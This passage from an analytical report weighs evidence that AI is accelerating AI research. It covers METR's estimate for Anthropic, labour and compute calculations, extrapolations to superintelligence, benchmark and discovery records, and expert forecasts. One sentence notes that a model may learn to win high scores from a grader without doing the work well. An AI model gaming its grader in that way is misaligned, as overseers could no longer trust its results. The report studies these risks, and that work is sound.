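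2. *Labour has to make up for experiments.* Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to √(K · L). With K on its old trend, L must rise by the square of the speed-up, which means 4-fold to 9-fold.

3. *Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.* After several months at the new pace, the remaining problems are harder than they would otherwise have been. More labour is then needed just to keep going at that pace, and Cotra arrives at about 10-fold, with a good deal of uncertainty.

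Like Greenblatt, she uses tenfold labour to mean that it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

The next table starts from a simple version of the calculation and changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case, progress has doubled, software accounted for two thirds of past progress, labour and experiments matter equally, and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

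| Changed assumption | Speed-up of software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.3-fold |
| Software supplied half of past progress | 3 | 9-fold |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 4 | 16-fold |
| AI caused 80% of the extra pace | 2.2 | 4.8-fold |
| Experiment compute is twice its old trend | 2.5 | 3.1-fold |
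| Labour's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 2.5 | 21-fold |
| Ideas get harder for six months | 2.5 | 32-fold |

In the last row, software progress runs at 2.5 times the ordinary pace for six months, which adds nine months of progress. If software efficiency normally triples every year, it ends up 2.3 times as high as it otherwise would. If b = 1 in the growth equation, each doubling of efficiency halves what a given research effort achieves, so effort has to rise by a further factor of 2.3, and labour by the square of that, which is 5.2. After three months, the total increase in labour would be 14-fold. Cotra's 10-fold corresponds to less than two months at this pace, to weaker diminishing returns, or to a pace that picked up gradually.

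The assumption about experiment compute may be the hardest to check from outside. If Anthropic moved chips from other work to experiments, it needed less help from AI. METR saw detailed figures on compute, but the public has no account of how the company divided its chips.

Cotra notes that her result is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. If the polls overstate the gain in value by as much as the speed answers in METR's own survey did, the 12-fold figure would shrink to between 5.6-fold and 8-fold. Cotra's calculation can also produce almost any figure from 3 to 30, so its agreement with a poll is only weak support for her result.

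Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, gave a lower estimate for a slightly earlier period, the second quarter. Kwa concluded from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Both estimates could be right if AI's help grew quickly over the summer or extended well beyond programming.

One conclusion holds under most of these changes. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, and experiment compute stayed on its old trend, AI labour can replace experiments better than the most pessimistic estimates suggest. If labour and experiment compute were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress. Doubling the overall pace would require more than that: software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, or 2.2 times if AI caused 80% of the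 increase. The argument fails if the overall pace is only 1.4 times the old one.

### Extrapolating to superintelligence

If better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner, the doubled pace should soon rise further. Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" of this process leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson also reaches superintelligence in about a year, provided that software improvements alone can keep the process going.

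That condition is hard to meet. Cotra's second step gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If b is 1, the returns to adding labour alone are r = 0.5, and fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. Forethought's rule that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers would raise r to 1, which is on the borderline. Strong diminishing returns therefore imply that AI is already providing an enormous amount of labour, but they also make it harder for more labour to produce an explosion. Before full automation, AI's contribution can grow faster than these equations suggest, because AI also keeps taking over new tasks.

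How much progress the next twelve months would bring depends on how the acceleration develops, and there are very few data on that. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the pace stayed at 1.7, the next twelve months would contain 1.7 years of ordinary progress. If the overall pace kept growing by the same factor every six months, doubling in a year, they would contain about 2.5 years. If only AI's contribution, which rose from 0.2 to 0.7, kept growing by a factor of 3.5 every six months, they would contain about 4.1 years, which would be a sudden jump. Two uncertain estimates are too few to tell which projection is right, and even four years of progress might not be enough for superintelligence.

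The staff polls do not clearly show the loop getting stronger either. The reported gain in output rose from 4-fold in March to 12-fold in October. AECI rose by about 17 points over those seven months, at a rate of 29 points a year, so each point corresponded to about 6.5% more output. That is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the preceding period, and well below the 15% they thought necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. But the two polls covered different groups and used different methods, and a point on AECI may not be equivalent to a point on Epoch's index.

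A one-year extrapolation also assumes that training and testing can speed up along with research, that the improvements don't soon reach a ceiling, that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to everything else, and that neither the company nor a government slows the work down. METR's finding makes the first stages of an explosion more believable. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The finding provides much less evidence about the later stages.

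### Objections and replies

METR studied only Anthropic. Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in October. The LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November data also count against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and similar help from AI should produce a similar speed-up. In November, OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens as in July and wrote far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

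These data do not measure how fast OpenAI's models are improving. A shortage of chips could hold the number of experiments steady while AI helps researchers choose better ones. Still, more research activity without more experiments is roughly what the compute-bottleneck argument predicts. Acceleration at one leading company would be enough for a sudden jump. But when the evidence comes from one company, it is easier to mistake something peculiar to that company for a general effect of AI.

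The scores may also reflect better preparation for benchmarks. Developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. dprkay suspects that this could make scores follow straight lines regardless of how real abilities change. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy. It also had measurements from the main training runs, which deliberate tuning to benchmarks should affect less, but the redactions prevent readers from checking whether these measurements show the same trend.

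Even real gains may be narrow. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. Naam's comparison of benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of internal work is a reason to take this limitation seriously. One reply is that much AI research is itself well specified, such as making a training program faster, so narrow gains can still help with further research. They would help less with deciding which experiments are worth running.

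The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. METR mentions that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, the current 29 points would be a 1.45-fold acceleration, not 1.9-fold. However, the blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, that Anthropic had earlier progressed slightly faster on the public index than OpenAI did before it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's earlier pace looks slow mainly in comparison with OpenAI's pace after that.

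That comparison suggests a rival explanation for the whole acceleration. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same one-time change, about a year later. If so, each company sped up once and Anthropic caught up, so the industry's leading edge is not improving four times as fast as before.

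This is a strong objection to attributing the whole doubling to AI. METR partly agrees, since it too thinks non-AI factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR's claim is about what keeps the pace high now, and the evidence for it is redacted. The two explanations make different predictions. If the switch to reasoning was the main cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new line or fall below it as the easier gains run out. If AI's growing help is the main cause, the line should bend upwards. dprkay thinks the line may already have bent, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about 2 times now, but that the apparent change could also be noise.

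Finally, Anthropic had money at stake, because it planned to list its shares on the stock market later that month in what could be the largest such offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Evidence that its models speed up their own development could attract investors. It could also alarm regulators, and in September the company's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The warning to investors about the threshold is weak evidence by itself, because companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

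METR did not stand to gain from the listing, and its estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had given the public in August. But METR depends on companies for access, and it warned that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, but it decided which of the supporting evidence investors would see.

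## Public records of AI progress and discovery

People outside the companies cannot see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they can track released models' benchmark scores and count published proofs, security flaws and programming contest records. If AI research is speeding itself up, some of these measures should eventually start rising faster.

### Four measures of capability

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

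Epoch compared eight curves on each measure. One was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five kept getting steeper, and the most extreme was a hyperbola. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch tested how well each one predicted later data. It fitted the curves to the early data, measured their prediction errors over the next six months, added another data point and repeated the process.

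Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data do not rule out that progress is still accelerating.

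A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

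### How a new training method bends the curve

Within a few months in 2024, companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power for each answer, and had them write out their reasoning. None of this required AI systems to do research, but on a chart the resulting gains can look much like gains from self-improvement.

Suppose a company's score on some index rises by 8 points a year for two years. The company then adopts a new training method, and the score rises by 16 points a year for the next two. The five yearly scores are 100, 108, 116, 132 and 148. A quadratic curve that steepens over time fits all of them to within 1.5 points. For the third year after the data end, this curve predicts a gain of 27 points. If the score instead keeps rising at the same rate as under the new method, the gain will be 16 points.

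More data would help distinguish a change of method from a feedback loop, but companies may find several new methods in a row, and AI systems may help find them. Reasoning models are also much better at programming than their predecessors, so the 2024 change of method could have started the loop that people are now looking for.

Newer scores have not settled the matter. Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is "just one data point". By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a training run with slightly more than twice the compute could account for the whole gap. The score also fits nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic is now getting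 the same one-time boost that OpenAI got in 2024.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush compare public records from before and after January 2026. The records show what people and AI systems together have discovered, whereas benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

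Reports of security flaws rose the most. The last column of the table assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

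AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but AI is mentioned for only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws. Many of the new discoveries are minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 were low severity, although the number of more serious ones rose from 2 to 14. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws reported was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited was only 10% higher.

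The increase continued after August. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, counts flaws that let an attacker break into a company's internet-facing systems without a login or a click from anyone inside. There were about 126 per quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. Saxe thinks such figures mostly reflect defenders finding more bugs. Some of the rise also comes from funding, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing flaws.

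METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers per month rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts can mislead. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that researchers across many fields were posting more papers, with the fastest growth in AI, but that the papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures. Famous lists of open problems are a better guide, but they are short. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from the five lists that METR checked.

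Those findings were soon out of date. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, of which its model had solved about 63% completely and another 27% in special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

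The third group of records is the most relevant to a feedback loop, because better algorithms can make AI more efficient. METR followed seven of these records and found no clear acceleration in any. Stockfish, the chess program, has kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. The best theoretical method for multiplying large matrices had not improved since 2024.

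Two of the seven are contests to train a small neural network as fast as possible, and AI has set records in both. In one, which uses a standard collection of small images, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the best time by about 23%. In the other, which uses a small language model, AI made five of the record-setting improvements. Neither contribution was unusually large by historical standards. But progress in the language-model contest became steadier from September 2025, after eight slow months, and contestants may have used AI without mentioning it.

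Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since AI had recently done so well on individual optimisation problems. One possible reason is that companies keep such discoveries to themselves. For example, OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. None of the seven records would capture that gain. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders develop leading language models. Progress in public contests could therefore stall while research inside the companies speeds up. But the contest records are also what we would expect if AI were not yet very good at finding new algorithms.

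### Why many discoveries can come at once

Discoveries can come in a burst even when AI improves at a steady rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 open problems, difficulty follows a bell curve with an average of 180 points on some index and a standard deviation of 10. AI starts at 150 points on the same index and improves by exactly 15 a year. It solves about 7 problems in the first year, 43 in the second and 43 in the third. Discoveries rise suddenly because many of the problems are similarly difficult, and they nearly stop once AI has solved most of the set.

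A company's decisions can concentrate discoveries into an even shorter period. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that each published result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole project cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. Once a model is good enough, a company can buy hundreds of results whenever it likes and publish them on one day.

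The results also do little to improve the next model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372, although he expects some of their ideas would prove useful if people understood them. Discoveries speed up AI research only if they reduce the cost of training, improve the models or make experiments more informative.

Yet AI's progress in mathematics makes one part of the case for a sudden jump more plausible. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no discovery by a language model. Within about a year and a half, AI was solving dozens of famous problems. If many problems in AI research are also close to one another in difficulty, AI could go from solving few of them to solving most of them just as quickly. But testing an idea in AI research may mean waiting for a training run, which mathematicians don't have to do to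 check a proof.

### Todd's reading of the spring

Anthropic's Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of schedule when the company announced it in April 2026. On Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
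- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating. (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so it was probably a much larger model.)
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

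Todd found the first two most plausible. He thought AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

He also looked at revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But this need not mean that any company's growth was accelerating. If one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has 10% and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The price of renting AI chips was another possible sign. It usually falls by about 30% a year, but had risen by 30% in four months. That would happen if AI labour were becoming more valuable, but also if a popular product had used up the spare chips.

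Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months: the time horizon of Mythos at an 80% success rate, the ECI scores of the next major models, Anthropic's revenue, chip prices, and better estimates of how much AI helps researchers. The first proved hard to use because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure a horizon as long as the one Todd had extrapolated for Mythos, about 40 hours at a 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues later measured 27 hours on harder tasks, which suggests that his extrapolation was too high.

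Later evidence on the other indicators points towards an acceleration. Fable 5.2 scored above the ECI trend, and METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. Todd may have been right about AI's help in the spring, if that help grew quickly afterwards, or he may have underestimated it from the start. His idea that Mythos was just a larger model explains only part of the data, since dprkay found a faster pace even after allowing for a one-time jump.

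### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow areas, but he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further improvement requires exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. AI could therefore become more impressive for years without progress speeding up.

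Naam's estimate of the loop is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated 9% per ECI point, less than a factor of two below their 15% threshold. Most of the difference could come from assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. In their calculation, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would correspond to a gain of only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold, close to Todd's and Ryan Greenblatt's estimates. Someone who trusts the staff's figure more than these outside estimates should therefore think the loop is much closer to sustaining itself than Naam does.

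He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. If he meant any acceleration at all, Epoch had already found some in April, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is further evidence against him. He is still right if he meant runaway acceleration, because a pace that has doubled need not keep rising. The many mathematical results do not count against him either, because he had already granted that AI has narrow abilities of this kind.

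In November, Naam criticised Anthropic's redactions and called on the company to publish as much as OpenAI does. He relied instead on figures from OpenAI and Google, which imply that OpenAI's models could handle internal tasks of only about 12 minutes at an 80% success rate. His objection is reasonable, but the redactions are a reason to be unsure about Anthropic, not to assume that it resembles its competitors. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

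### Blind spots of public records

Companies use their best models before they release them, and the delay varies. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart, and the second scores 10 points higher. Its real pace is 20 points a year. If it releases the first after one month and the second after four, the public sees 13 points a year. If the delays are reversed, the public sees 40. A slowdown or acceleration of this size over a few months therefore means little by itself. METR's access to unreleased models let it avoid this problem at Anthropic.

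Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because the record rises in many small steps instead of a few large ones. Epoch drew straight lines between successive records to reduce this effect, and still found an acceleration. Discoveries are often dated by when they were announced rather than when they were made. Microsoft publishes most of its security flaws in monthly batches, and a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős warns that a solution may be decades older than its entry.

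A capabilities index keeps working after its older benchmarks become too easy, but the newest scores then depend on only a few harder tests. Epoch now calculates the probability that one model is more capable than another, and puts it at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the order of two leading models is uncertain, a change in the pace of progress over a few months is even harder to detect.

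Whether a model looks ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. Todd had read that Mythos was on trend on Epoch's index but well ahead on Anthropic's, and thought the two indices used different benchmarks. A commenter pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which somebody had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was well ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models but about where the industry trend predicted.

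Finally, scores rise with computing power as well as with better software. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Steady growth of this kind produces a straight line on an index such as the ECI, so it cannot explain a bend. But a company can still put a much larger share of its chips into one model or use more computing power for each answer. The capacity for running AI agents has also grown faster than raw computing power, at 4.6-fold in one year, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. To separate the effects of better software from those of more computing power, outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each model and each test, and companies rarely publish those figures.

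## Whether gains in AI research spread to other abilities

Even if software progress became ten times faster, AI systems might not far surpass people at most intellectual work. For that to happen, companies would have to turn cheaper AI into more capable AI, and the new capability would have to extend to work that is very different from AI research.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Many growth models describe what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", in which AI becomes cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-4's on a mathematics benchmark, has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for part of this. For the same money, a company could run 100 times as many copies after about eight months at the faster rate, or about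 two years at the slower rate, but no copy would be better at mathematics than GPT-4 was.

A company can try to use the savings to gain new abilities, most simply by giving many copies the same problem. How well this works depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. The table shows results for a question with two possible answers, assuming the copies make mistakes independently.

| Chance that one copy is right | 101 copies, and a test identifies a right answer | 101 copies, and the majority decides |
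|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 64% | almost 0% |
| 40% | almost 100% | 2% |
| 60% | almost 100% | 98% |

Extra copies of a model turn a rare success into a dependable one if there is a reliable test for correct answers. Otherwise, they help only if each copy is already right more often than wrong. In practice, copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a benchmark of visual reasoning, includes a question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. A million more copies would probably give the same answer. Elorian picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

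Letting a model reason for longer has worked very well in mathematics and programming, but the benefit varies by task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that extra reasoning improved answers to text and symbolic questions much more than answers to questions about images. A model that has misread an image may reason at length from the wrong facts.

The best reason to expect new abilities is that more efficient training lets a company build a better model on the same chips. If Cunningham and colleagues' conversion held for a 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency, that gain would add about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. However, a single index can rise a lot while some abilities hardly change, and even with a better training method, a model still needs data or feedback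 to learn from.

### The data limit

Language models have learned mainly from internet text and from experts' demonstrations. As mentioned earlier, the supply of text is growing too slowly, and experts can demonstrate only what they can do. Chan and colleagues expect that people may struggle to produce useful examples for superhuman systems.

Mathematics and programming offer a way around this. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This procedure doesn't limit the model to human ability, because the program only has to recognise a solution, not find one. Programs can also check much AI research this way.

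Chan and colleagues point out that advances in biology may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. A forecast of next year's economy can be checked against a clear answer, but only after a year. The outcome of a manager's decision may be known within months, but it also depends on luck and other people's decisions. Suppose one way of reorganising a company succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 800 comparable reorganisations of each type. No company reorganises that many times, while a computer can run 800 short programs in minutes. In politics, people also disagree about what counts as success.

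Past records can make up for some of this. A company can train a model to forecast events that have already happened, if the model has not read about them. But records of past decisions show only what followed the option somebody chose, and a superhuman manager or politician would often choose an option nobody had tried.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

The data limit is less serious if training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* with a small language model of 4 billion parameters. They trained copies of the model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and how the answers were scored. For some copies, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the correct one. For others, the whole response was graded by a reward model, a second AI system trained on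 people's preferences between answers.

The table shows some of the results in per cent. The last two columns come from tests in which an AI judge compares the model's responses to open-ended requests with those of another model.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
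| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, automatic checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Half mathematics and half open-ended requests, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved responses to open-ended requests, which have no checkable answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was 45% as large as the gain from training directly on such requests, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large.

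Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. Another model trained from the same starting point, but on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two open-ended tests, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. If this holds for larger models, an AI workforce could not make its successors good at everything just by generating more mathematics and programming problems.

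Reward models are one way to train on tasks without checkable answers, and they need not be large. Training with a 3-billion-parameter reward model produced a slightly higher Arena-Hard score than training with an 8-billion-parameter one (80.3% against 79.4%), though a lower AlpacaEval score. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) proposes a training method that exploits this difference using rubrics (written grading criteria). But a grader trained on human preferences may fail to recognise an answer that is better than people can appreciate, and a model may learn to get high scores from the grader without doing the work well.

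These experiments were very different from work at a frontier laboratory. Yin and colleagues tested small models on single responses, not projects lasting weeks, and an answer that a judge prefers is not necessarily good advice. Some of the improvement may also come from teaching a raw model to respond like an assistant, which a company's existing models already do. Much stronger models still have trouble with some uncheckable work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

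### Strengths and weaknesses in 2026

AI systems are now helping to solve famous mathematical problems and complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, yet they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when only one of several tries had to be correct.

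The questions come in groups of four close variants. When models had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variants, the top five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so the best models are much more reliable than the worst.

Small failure rates matter more in long projects. If each step of a 100-step project succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the project succeeds only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This example is too pessimistic because AI agents can often find and fix their own mistakes, but anyone who relies on an agent has to know that it will do so.

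Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in perceptual skills. Both benchmarks focus on known weaknesses of models. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

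The visual weakness probably has little to do with uncheckable answers, because a program can draw a scene with seven mugs and label it with the correct count. Faster AI research might therefore fix much of this weakness quickly. Improving a model's judgement about which company to buy would be harder, because no program can generate the right answers.

Performance is also uneven within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These failures show that a program can be hard for agents to write even when it can be tested. They also affect the feedback loop directly, because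 progress on inference can reduce the cost of running AI researchers.

### How far superhuman ability might extend

AI systems might become superhuman at AI research and remain ordinary at other work. Current evidence fits this outcome best, but does not show that AI has reached it. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup in progress at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, and AI agents still have trouble deciding which research is worth doing.

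Gains might not stay confined to AI research for long. AI research involves planning, writing, weighing evidence and coordinating a team, so a system that mastered all of this would already have many of the skills that other professions need. A company could also assign its AI researchers to the remaining gaps. They might write thousands of realistic exercises in accounting or law, build graders for them and train the next model on the results.

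That could lead to superhuman performance at most work done on a computer. Success in mathematics and programming makes this believable, and the experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that training can improve open-ended work too. Many office tasks can also be partly checked, because accounts have to balance and a contract has to contain the agreed terms. But AI companies have far more data on their own work than on the work of an insurer or a government ministry, and negotiating access to those organisations' data could take months. There is also little evidence that a grader trained on human judgements can take a model far beyond the best people. The evidence therefore doesn't show that broad gains in computer-based work would arrive in the same year as a jump in AI research ability.

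The claim that AI would become superhuman at nearly everything goes well beyond the evidence. Nearly everything would include laboratory science, manual skills and decisions whose results take years to appear. Chan and colleagues accept that systems might be superhuman in some scientific fields but not at manipulating objects.

Physical experiments would delay progress towards this outcome, though by how much depends on how well AI systems choose them. Suppose each experiment on living cells takes two weeks, and solving a problem normally takes 50 experiments in sequence, or almost two years. An AI system that chose its experiments well enough to need only five would finish in ten weeks. More laboratories would allow more experiments at once, and simulations could replace some of them. But no AI system could make the cells grow in an afternoon, and a simulation is useful only if earlier experiments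 have made it accurate.

These delays limit the effects of an ability as well as its development. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, regulation and building supply chains for specialised materials take time. AI could design a vaccine in a day, for example, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to patients. Patients might therefore not benefit until a year or more after an AI system became far better than any biologist at designing treatments.

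## Forecasts and expert surveys

Nobody has seen an AI company run without human researchers, so the chance that full automation would cause a sudden jump in capabilities is still partly a matter of judgement. Forecasters put numbers on that judgement, which makes it possible to check its accuracy later.

### A pilot survey on threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025). The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

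This event is not quite the same as a sudden jump. Ordinary growth in 2027 followed by five years' worth in 2028 would count. But if growth stayed ordinary until mid-2028 and three years' worth then arrived in six months, that clear sudden jump would not count, because the two-year total would be only four and a half years' worth. Growth in chips also contributes to effective compute, although both groups thought a large acceleration there was unlikely. They expected improvements made after the main training to be the most likely to speed up.

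In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The gap between 20% and 8% may therefore come partly from different readings of the question. The sample was also tiny, and three of the eight experts had neither a relevant graduate degree nor experience of machine-learning research.

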